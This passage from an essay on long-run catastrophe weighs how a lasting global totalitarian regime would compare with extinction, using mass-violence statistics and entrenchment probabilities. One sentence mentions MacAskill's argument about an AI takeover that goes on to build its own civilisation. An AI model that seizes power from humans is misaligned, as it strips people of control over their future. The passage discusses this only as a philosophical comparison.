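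A more general doubt is that the effects of anything we do now will fade over such long periods. Many people who hold this view make an exception for human extinction, because nobody would be left to reverse it. MacAskill argues that they can't easily make the same exception for a takeover by AI. The AI would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad in the long run is predicting that it matters who holds power at the start. They then need a reason not to predict the same about a human dictator.

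### If it lasted only a few centuries

Most of these doubts are about whether a regime could last thousands or millions of years, but it could be catastrophic in far less time. The LessWrong post *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 153 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, about 60% of the total, to totalitarian regimes. Its classification of regimes and motives is uncertain. The regimes responsible ruled only part of the world, most of them for a few decades.

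Deaths are also a poor measure of life under such a regime. The same post estimates that North Korea has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, while most of its 26 million people live in poverty and without basic freedoms. If a similar regime ruled the whole world for 300 years and births continued at today's rate of about 130 million a year, some 40 billion people would be born under it, roughly five times the number alive today.

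*Beyond Existential Risk* counts a stable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe only if the world never escapes from it. If civilisation recovered after 300 years of tyranny and lasted a million years, those 300 years would make up 0.03% of that time. Someone who cared only about the very long run might treat them as a terrible delay.

But people living under the regime could not know that it would end after 300 years. If each stage of entrenchment succeeds 90% of the time, a regime that had just completed its fifth stage would have ruled for 310 years, and its chance of reaching 1.3 million years would have risen from 17% to 28%. The regime's decisions could also outlast it. If it was in power when people began to settle other star systems, it could choose who received them, and if those systems were easy to defend, the new owners might keep them long after the regime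 fell.
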